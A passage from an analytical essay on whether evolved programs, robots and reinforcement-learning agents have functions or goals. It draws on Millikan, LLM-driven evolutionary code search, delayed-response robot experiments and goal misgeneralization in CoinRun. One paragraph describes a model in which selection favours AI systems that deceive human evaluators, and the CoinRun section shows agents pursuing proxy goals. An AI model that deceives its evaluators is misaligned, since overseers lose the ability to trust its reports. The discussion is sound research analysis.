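### Accidents and failures

A trait doesn't have a function just because it is often copied. Suppose a left turn followed by a right turn sits in the same branch as the WRITE. The turns will often pass to offspring along with the WRITE, but they have no function if disabling them in an ancestor wouldn't have changed the ancestor's success.

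Inert code can have a less obvious function, though. Suppose crossover cuts a program at a random instruction, and a cut at any of its ten working instructions ruins it. Adding 30 inert instructions reduces the chance of ruin from 100% to 25%. If the inert code spread for that reason, its function is to protect the working instructions, even though removing it would not change the agent's behavior.

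The historical view also explains how code can malfunction. Suppose a mutation swaps the sides in a descendant of program B, so that it always turns away from the lamp. Its READ comes from code that spread by producing correct turns, and the READ now fails to do what it is for. The same reversed program in generation 0 would also score zero, but nothing in it would be malfunctioning.

On this view, a part can have a purpose even if it usually fails to achieve it. Millikan notes that a typical mating display may attract no mate. Similarly, if program B's memory survives a long corridor in only 12% of trials, the WRITE is still for the turn, provided that such successes gave its ancestors their advantage.

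If the experimenter reversed the scoring rule, this standard wouldn't change right away, and program B's WRITE and READ would still be doing what they are for. The standard also applies where there is no score. Early in a run of Bejjani and colleagues' world, agents that drifted ashore and died weren't failing at anything if no ancestor had benefited from such trips. Later, after trips ashore for biomass had spread because they fed ancestors, an agent that made one and found nothing would have failed by this standard.

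The history of selection can also explain what the number 128 stands for in the step-counting program. The loop's ability to count that far spread because, on the training paths, the count ended where the path ended. The loop's function on those paths is to turn the program back at the end. On the lengthened path it failed at that function, even though none of its instructions had broken.

### The identical program without a history

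The random copy of program B is a small version of a case that Millikan discusses. She imagines molecules coming together by accident to form an exact double of you. The double's heart would circulate blood, but that wouldn't be its function. She accepts that many people would disagree, and thinks they would be making the same mistake as someone who takes fool's gold for gold. She is proposing what functions are, as a chemist proposes what water is by saying that it is H₂O, rather than analysing how people use the word "function".

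She also points out that nothing nearly as complex as a person has ever arisen without the right history. This point is weaker for short programs. If a program like B needed six particular instructions in order, from a set of ten, one random program in a million would match. A generation 0 of 1,000 programs would contain a match in about one run in 1,000, and a computer could easily do that many runs.

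Besides appealing to improbability, she argues that nothing in an accidental double can be defective, because there is no standard for it to fall short of. This seems acceptable for the random program. If its memory cell lost its contents, it would turn differently and disappoint someone who wanted correct turns, but the program itself would not be defective.

A stranger consequence is that the program could easily acquire a function. Suppose an experimenter keeps it because it scored 1.0 and runs a copy the next day. The copy exists because of what the original did, so it seems to meet Millikan's condition. The copy's WRITE would then be for the turn, although the original's was not. This distinction is consistent, but it concerns only where the code came from.

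### Code kept for one effect and used for another

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" in 1982 for traits that evolution puts to a new use. Feathers, for example, may have spread through mating displays before they helped with warmth or flight. The step-counter's loop had been in its final form for about 900 generations before it could guide the program along right-turn paths. Until then, selection could have kept the loop only for its other effects, presumably on left-turn paths. When a mutation first let the loop guide the program along right-turn paths, doing so was not yet its function.

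It is harder to say when an old function ends. Suppose a WRITE helped ancestors avoid bumping into the lamp for 500 generations, but for the last 20 it has helped only at the fork. Some philosophers count only recent selection, so on their view the WRITE's function would be to help the agent turn at the fork. But even with a complete record of the ancestry, someone has to decide how many generations count as recent.

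Selection can also depend on what the rest of the population is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Christie and colleagues that this is common in nature and makes simple accounts of selected effects unreliable. The program in the corridor is a simple case because its score doesn't depend on other programs' turns, but trips ashore in Bejjani and colleagues' world are more complicated. Each agent that collects biomass leaves less for the next, so the benefit that explains why the trips spread may be much smaller later.

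### The purpose of a part and the goal of an agent

Selection history explains why the WRITE is in the program, but it doesn't help someone who has the code predict what the program will do, because the evolved and random copies of program B will do the same thing in any corridor. History does help someone who hasn't seen the code, because a program that survived many generations of lamp trials will probably get the next trial right.

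The mechanist can therefore accept selected functions as part of the explanation of how a program came to exist. How its parts work together now is a separate question. Cummins used "function" for the contribution a part makes to what a system can do, and in this sense the WRITE has the same function in both copies. Millikan finds this notion illuminating but distinguishes it from purpose. For example, clouds contribute to the water cycle by producing rain, but producing rain isn't their purpose.

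A part's function is also different from an agent's goal. As Okasha points out, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. The function of a behaviour can also differ from the agent's goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day. He thought their goal was to keep the light constant, while the function of the movement was to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that a function can be something that merely accompanies the goal.

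Two effects are harder to separate when one leads to the other. Program C reaches the correct arm by following a wall, so if reaching the arm helped its ancestors, reaching the wall did too. By Okasha's reasoning, choosing one of these effects as "the" function is partly a matter of convention.

The parts of an agent can have functions without the agent having a goal. Every instruction in Koza's ant could have a selected function without the ant representing any outcome. The effects for which selection kept the parts all helped ancestors to leave copies. Biologists sometimes treat animals as if this were their goal, as when they say that a rat kills malformed offspring because she doesn't want to waste resources on them. But every evolved agent would have this goal, so it wouldn't explain why one uses a memory cell and another follows a wall.

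### When a language model proposes the changes

Ordinary genetic programming changes programs through mutation and crossover, without regard to what a change might be good for. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, replaces these operations with a language model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies task instructions, starting code and an evaluator. The system gives the language model a prompt and earlier programs, and the model writes modified code. The system then scores the result and saves only the best correct programs to its database.

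*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) presents DeepEvolve, which adds a research step to AlphaEvolve and uses the results to guide changes to the code. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applies an AlphaEvolve-style search to a mathematical problem about matrices, without training the model on that problem.

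In these systems, code may have a function before selection has acted on it. Millikan argues that an item can get its function, which she calls a derived function, from the device that produced it, if the device's function is to bring about some effect by producing such items. Developers train language models to write code that does what a user asks, so requested code plausibly has a derived function on its first run. The table shows how this applies to a WRITE that later spreads because it leads to correct turns.

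| Source of the WRITE | Function on the first run | Function after it spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | None | The turn, from selection |
| Model asked to remember the lamp for the fork | The turn, from the request | The turn, from both |
| Model asked only to raise the score | Raising the score, from the request | Also the turn, from selection |
| Model asked to log sensor readings | Logging, from the request | Also the turn, from selection |

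None of this requires the model to have intentions. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, treats the successors that an AI program designs as a mechanical result of its code, and considers it unhelpful here to attribute intentions to the program. A derived function is compatible with this view because it only requires the model to have a function itself.

Harris also sets out the Price equation, a standard result in evolutionary theory that separates the effects of selection and variation. Let *z* be 1 for a program that has a working write-and-read pair and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

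change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + average of (*z′* − *z*) over the selected parents

where *f* is a program's fitness, *f̄* is the population's average fitness, and *z′* is the share of a program's children that have the pair. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of variation. Suppose that 10% of programs have the pair and score 1.0, the rest score 0.5, and programs become parents in proportion to their scores. The chances of gaining and losing the pair below are invented for illustration.

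| | Random mutation | Model told the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a child gains the pair | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Chance that a child loses the pair | 10% | 2% |
| Change due to selection | +8.2 points | +8.2 points |
| Change due to variation | −1.8 points | +40.5 points |
| Share with the pair in the next generation | 16.4% | 58.7% |

With random mutation, selection accounts for all of the increase. With the model, proposals account for about five-sixths of it. In that case, the pair gets its function from both selection and design, but its spread is due much more to design.

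Selection can still favour effects that nobody requested. In Harris's model, evolution selects for both capability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to the fitness an AI gets from its real capability. On the historical view, deceiving evaluators could then be a selected function of some code, even if the prompt asked for something else.

Researchers could estimate the influence of the prompt by varying it. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) compares versions of an evolutionary system that give the model no domain knowledge, a general hint or a hint about the specific task. Researchers could run a similar experiment in the corridor and also choose parents at random. If the write-and-read pair still became common, selection would have contributed little to its spread. Even without hints, though, the model's variations wouldn't be blind, because it was trained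 on human-written code.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, another system from 2025, complicates this further because its coding agents modify their own code. Their language model stays fixed while the code around it changes, and the system tests each new version and keeps an archive of working ones. If a routine for editing code spread because earlier copies of it produced better agents, it has a selected function, and the code it writes can have functions derived from that one. People still contribute part of the design by supplying the tests and the original prompts. In Harris's model, a program's long-run success depends on both its own fitness and the success of its descendants, so an editing routine could spread because of improvements that appear only several generations later.

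## Tests that separate the views

Program B's behavior in the conditions it evolved in doesn't favor any of the three views about goals, because they all lead to the same predictions. Someone who has traced its instructions expects it to turn left after a lamp on the left, as does someone who describes it as trying to reach the lamp's side, or someone who knows only that such turns kept its ancestors in the population. The predictions differ when an experimenter changes something that stayed fixed throughout selection.

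### Three disturbances in the corridor

In an example trial, the lamp lights up on the left and then goes dark. The experimenter interferes when the agent is halfway to the fork.

One test is to change the memory cell from 1 to 2. Program B then wrongly turns right. Program C has no memory cell, so it keeps following the left-hand wall and turns correctly.

Another test is to push the agent across to the right-hand wall. Program B still reads a 1 at the fork and turns left. Program C now follows the right-hand wall and goes the wrong way. Each program succeeds under the disturbance that makes the other fail, which is better evidence than a single failure. If the experimenter had only pushed C, its wrong turn might have been because the push upset its steering in some general way.

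The experimenter can also block the mouth of the left arm with a barrier, without changing the agent. A side passage starts at the right-hand wall of the corridor and runs behind the start to the far end of the left arm. If the agent is trying to reach the lamp's side, we would expect it to take this passage. Program B turns left at the fork and gets no further than the barrier. Program C follows the wall across the face of the barrier, along the far side of the junction and into the right arm, where the trial ends.

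The table adds program D and a new hypothetical program, E. Program D stores the coordinates of the arm's end and steps closer to them. Program E stores the same coordinates, but it also has a map, marks blocked cells on it and searches it for another route.

| What the experimenter does | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | Left | Left | Left |
| Reverses the stored side or target | Right | Left | Right | Right |
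| Pushes the agent to the right-hand wall | Left | Right | Left | Left |
| Blocks the left arm but leaves a detour | Stops at the barrier | Goes into the right arm | Stops at the barrier | Takes the detour |

Program D fails at the barrier because every route around it begins with a step away from the program's target. Only E behaves as the goal description predicts.

A supporter of goal descriptions can naturally explain the reversed memory by saying, in Dennett's terms, that program B still wants to reach the lamp's side but now believes the lamp was on the right. But unless observers know that B uses a memory cell, they can't tell that editing the cell changes B's "belief" and pushing B doesn't. The reverse is true for C. The goal description gives the right answers here only after someone has supplied the mechanism. At the barrier, the supporter could add that B doesn't know about the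 passage, how to go back, or that it is stuck, but each addition brings the description closer to a list of B's instructions.

A goal description adds predictive power when an agent recovers from a disturbance its ancestors never faced, and does so by a new route. If its ancestors had often met barriers, for example, selection could have produced a separate response to them, and someone with a list of the training conditions could have predicted the recovery without mentioning a goal. If the agent recovers only by getting back onto its old path, a rule such as "return to the path" predicts that just as well. When the route is new, an observer who knows the goal can predict where the agent will end up without a list of the moves that take it there.

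One successful detour is weak evidence, though. Suppose the passage opens off the far wall of the right arm. Just by following its wall, Program C would reach the lamp's side by a route none of its ancestors had taken, and it would look clever. The experimenter therefore needs several layouts. An agent with an even chance of succeeding by luck in each layout would succeed in ten out of ten only once in 1,024 attempts, on average.

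### Robots that turn on a signal

Psychologists call tasks like the corridor task "delayed-response tasks", and roboticists call this one the road sign problem. Researchers have given it to simulated robots many times. When a robot succeeds, they first need to establish where it keeps the signal.

In *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, Ziemke and Thieme (2002) evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot with eight distance sensors and two light sensors. The sensors drove the wheels directly, but another part of the network could replace all the connection strengths at once, and evolution determined when it did so. Until the strengths were replaced, the robot always responded the same way to the same sensor readings. Ziemke and Thieme ran 1,000 generations of evolution for each of six mazes.

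In the simplest maze, the robot had to turn to the side the light had been on. The best robots never changed their connections during this task, so the signal can only have been preserved in their position and heading. If the light was on the left, the robot followed the left-hand wall to the goal. If it was on the right, the robot went on until it faced the far wall of the junction, then turned right. This strategy is close to program C.

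In the next maze, the robot had to turn to the side opposite the light. After a light on the left, it kept its original connections and turned right at the far wall. A light on the right caused it to switch to connections that made it follow the left-hand wall. Here the signal was the set of connections in use inside the robot.

The hardest maze had two lights before the first junction, and the second light meant the opposite of what it had meant in the simpler version. The robot switched connections exactly once for each of the four combinations of lights, but in three of them the lights did not trigger the switch. After a first light on the left, for example, the robot circled back towards the start and switched when it faced a wall there. The same new connections served three of the four combinations, so an observer could not tell from them which of those three the robot had passed. Ziemke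 and Thieme conclude that these internal settings anticipate future behaviour and do not represent the past.

That bears on whether program B's 1 is a record of the lamp or an instruction to turn left. In this robot, the internal state is closer to an instruction. It still doesn't represent an outcome, because nothing in the connections represents the place the robot reaches by following the wall.

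A robot in Rylatt's 2001 thesis, *Investigations into Controllers for Adaptive Autonomous Agents Based on Artificial Neural Networks*, is sometimes grouped with evolved agents but did not evolve. In a delayed-response task, it passed a notch in the wall and some steps later had to make a U-turn away from the notch's side. Rylatt drove the robot down the middle of the aisle by hand, recorded its sensor readings and the correct commands, and trained a network to reproduce the commands. The network fed part of its internal state back into itself, which gave it a short memory.

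To check that the memory held the signal, Rylatt started successful robots at different distances from the side walls. They still turned correctly, except when they started very close to the wall with the notch, so he ruled out the robot's path as the source of its success. Moving the robots after they reached the notch would have been a more direct test, because a robot that drifted to one side on seeing the notch might have passed his version. The memory lasted only about five steps on average. At medium delays, robots that failed usually turned the same way wherever the notch had been, as program A would.

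### Moving a robot that has already seen the signal

The more direct test appears in Carvalho and Nolfi (2016), *Cognitive Offloading Does Not Prevent but Rather Promotes Cognitive Development*. "Cognitive offloading" means storing information in one's surroundings, or in one's relation to them, as when someone leaves a letter by the front door as a reminder to mail it. The maze had two junctions in a row and four destinations, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. Two green objects in the first corridor, each on the left or the right, indicated which way to turn at each junction. The robot's starting position and heading varied, as did the corridor lengths.

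Carvalho and Nolfi compared three kinds of controller, evolving each in ten runs. The memoryless kind connected the sensors directly to the wheels. The second kind added six internal neurons, each of whose activity depended partly on its own previous activity. The third also linked those neurons to one another. In 600 trials, the best memoryless robot reached the correct destination 71.7% of the time, the best robot with unlinked neurons 92.8%, and the best with linked neurons 96.3%. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance. Over all ten runs, the three kinds did not differ significantly, so the comparison relies on the best robot of each kind.

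A memoryless robot chose correctly among four destinations a surprising 71.7% of the time. After two signals on the right, it moved to the right-hand side of the first corridor. After a signal on the right and then one on the left, it ended up in the middle. Both positions led to a right turn at the first junction, but one turn was tighter, so the robot ended up on a different side of the second corridor in each case. That side determined its second turn. A small separate network could predict the robot's final destination 84% of the time from its position and heading 40 cm before the first junction.

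The robots with internal neurons also stored the signal this way. They used their internal activity to approach the green objects more consistently and to keep the four paths further apart. A metre before the objects, the variance in their sideways position was about a third of the memoryless robot's.

Carvalho and Nolfi then pushed each robot to the opposite wall in mid-trial, leaving it at a position and heading on the path to a different destination. The table also includes a robot with linked neurons, which received random pushes in half of its trials during evolution.

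| Best robot | Correct when undisturbed | After a displacement | After a displacement and three seconds held in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 71.7% | Goes to the new path's destination in 98% of cases | Never recovers |
| Unlinked neurons | 92.8% | Goes to the new path's destination in 98% of cases | Never recovers |
| Linked neurons | 96.3% | Recovers in 60% of cases | Never recovers |
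| Linked neurons, evolved with pushes | Not significantly different from the row above | Recovers in most cases | Recovers in most cases |

The robots with unlinked and linked neurons perform almost equally well in normal trials, and an observer would ascribe the same goal to both. A displacement reveals a difference between them. The robot with unlinked neurons resembles program C, even though it has a memory, because it uses that memory for something else. Someone who inspected only its wiring might wrongly guess that the neurons held the signal.

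The robot with linked neurons keeps the signal in both places, but its internal trace fades quickly. When the experimenters held the robot still for one second after moving it, it recovered in only 20% of cases.

Its 60% is the closest these experiments come to showing recovery from a kind of disturbance that was absent during evolution, since no experimenter had pushed its ancestors. But noise in the sensors and motors sometimes carried robots onto the wrong path during evolution, and Carvalho and Nolfi say that the ability to recover helps with such errors. Selection may therefore have favoured recovery on a smaller scale. The robot in the last row recovers much better, but its ancestors were pushed often. In the disturbed trials, they had a 15% chance of being pushed 3 to 9 cm every 50 milliseconds, or about three pushes a second.

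Both robots recovered by returning to the path they had been on, so "return to the path for right-then-left" predicts their behaviour as well as "reach the right-then-left destination" does. Blocking that path would distinguish between the two descriptions. The closest result to such a test comes from the Sokoban networks, which were not evolved. They usually formed a better plan once researchers stopped forcing a bad one on them.

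Carvalho and Nolfi also tried to make robots store the signal internally instead of relying on sideways movement. They narrowed the corridors to 29 cm, which left the 17 cm wide robots little room to move sideways. Most of the evolved robots then learned to reach only one destination and succeeded in about a quarter of trials. Pushing the robots in every trial during evolution also reduced their performance.

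Their explanation is that selection favors starting a turn early. A robot that drifts left early makes a smoother left turn, and over the generations the drift begins earlier and earlier, until it begins when the robot sees the signal. The robot then no longer has to remember the signal before acting on it. Storing the signal in position also lets the robot use the same rules everywhere, whereas a robot that turns from memory has to decide when the memory should override its tendency to steer away from walls, and has poor information for deciding this.

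Animals may do something similar. Sloin and Stark (2019), in *Response and sample bridging in a primate short-term memory task*, note that rodents can solve some memory tasks by maintaining a pattern of movement during the delay. They measured the eye movements of two monkeys, whose heads were held still, in a task that required waiting and then reaching. During the delay, the monkeys' eye position was correlated with the direction they would reach. This correlation doesn't show that the monkeys relied on their eyes to remember, just as finding a register that tracks speed doesn't show that a program uses it.

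### The coin that moved

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can be directed at a different outcome from the one its training rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

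Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent kept its skill at dodging enemies and clearing obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

Measuring only how often the agent got the coin would have hidden this. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained a similar agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent being better at staying alive and not getting stuck, since it ran past the coin when it missed it.

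Getting the coin, reaching the wall at the end, and moving right are all goals that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the last two with levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It went through in all 114 cases, so the true rate of stopping there is probably below 3%.

They also looked at the "critic", the part of the training system that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the wall, and a coin in the picture made no discernible difference to them. The coin also had little influence on the part that chose actions, which the critic had guided in training and which went on moving right.

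Other agents went wrong in different ways. One had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour matter more than shape. Another was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests.

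The corridor could have the same problem. If every training trial had food at the end of the correct arm, "reach the lamp's side" and "reach the food" would both fit every turn, and only a trial with the food in the other arm would separate them. If ten features always occur together, ten goals fit equally well. A test with two options can at best halve that list, so finding the right goal would take at least four tests, assuming it is on the list.

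Some ambiguities can't be resolved by any test. Langosco and colleagues describe Amin and Singh's distinction between reward functions that lead to the same choices everywhere and ones that agree only in the situations observed so far. An example of the first kind is doubling every reward, which changes no choices and so can't be detected from behaviour. Moving the coin addresses the second kind of ambiguity.

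More varied training often narrows the range of possible goals before testing. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the moved-coin result and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could also find coins elsewhere. But in a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right-hand corner, an agent kept heading for the corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. *CoinRun* instead let an agent continue learning in the test levels without reward information, and reports that this agent did generalise to the coin.

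### When a goal prediction fails

A supporter of goal descriptions can reply that in all these failures the observer ascribed the wrong goal. Perhaps program B was only trying to turn towards the lamp, not to reach the lamp's side. This reply is fair in principle, since a failed prediction shows only that something in the description was wrong. But a patient observer can always find some goal that fits what has already happened.

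Langosco and colleagues show how to make the reply testable. After the agent had run past the coin, they proposed rival goals, built a level in which those goals predicted different actions, and used the agent's behaviour to choose between them. The hypothesis that the goal was to move right could have failed at the wall, but it held. It also predicts that the agent will get past whatever obstacles are in its way. This is somewhat less impressive than it sounds, since the same level generator had produced the obstacles in training.

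Program B's revised goal, "turn towards the lamp's side at the fork", predicts exactly what a table of lamp positions and turns predicts. It fits the program's behaviour only because it no longer predicts anything beyond the table. The same problem arises if someone says that the memoryless robot's goal is to go wherever its present path leads.

An agent can also fail competently without having an internal goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this kind of failure from a simple breakdown, in part by using Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices. By that standard, program B breaks down at the barrier, while program C, after a push, goes smoothly to the wrong arm as if its goal had changed. But C stores no outcome, and the push only changed which wall it was following. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show an agent searching for ways to satisfy an internal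 objective.

### What each view must concede

The mechanist can explain every result in the corridor table from the code, and reading the code is also the easiest way to predict programs B and C. Predicting program E from its code means working through its search by hand in each new maze, while "it will take an open route to the stored place" gives the destination at once. A mechanist who wants to describe E's behavior in general will end up with something very like a goal description. Real controllers are even harder to read. Carvalho and Nolfi had every connection strength in their robots, but they moved them to measure how well the robots could recover.

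Supporters of the pattern view have to accept that a pattern may not hold outside the training conditions. B and C shared a pattern, but it did not predict which of them would fail when the experimenter edited a cell or gave a push. A pattern is useful in new conditions only if we know how far it extends, and in these cases that information came from the mechanism or from further tests.

The internal-state view predicts that editing a stored outcome should send the agent to the new place, as it does with programs D and E. The other views don't predict this on their own. But D also shows that an agent can store an outcome and still fail to reach it when the direct route is blocked. Finding a memory isn't enough either, as the robot with unlinked neurons showed. And if different parts of one trained system favour different outcomes, as in CoinRun, it isn't obvious which outcome is the system's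 goal.

These tests can't detect the difference that the historical view draws between an evolved copy of program B and its random twin, but the view does help predict where an agent will be robust. Someone who knew only that experimenters had pushed one robot's ancestors would have expected that robot to recover best. But a selected function is a poor guide to what an agent will do when things that always occurred together in the past no longer do. Reinforcement learning doesn't select among copies, though its rewards play a similar role. Since only the coin brought a reward, the historical view most naturally implies that running to the right was *for* getting the coin. Anyone who took that to be the agent's aim would have wrongly expected it to turn back when it missed the coin.
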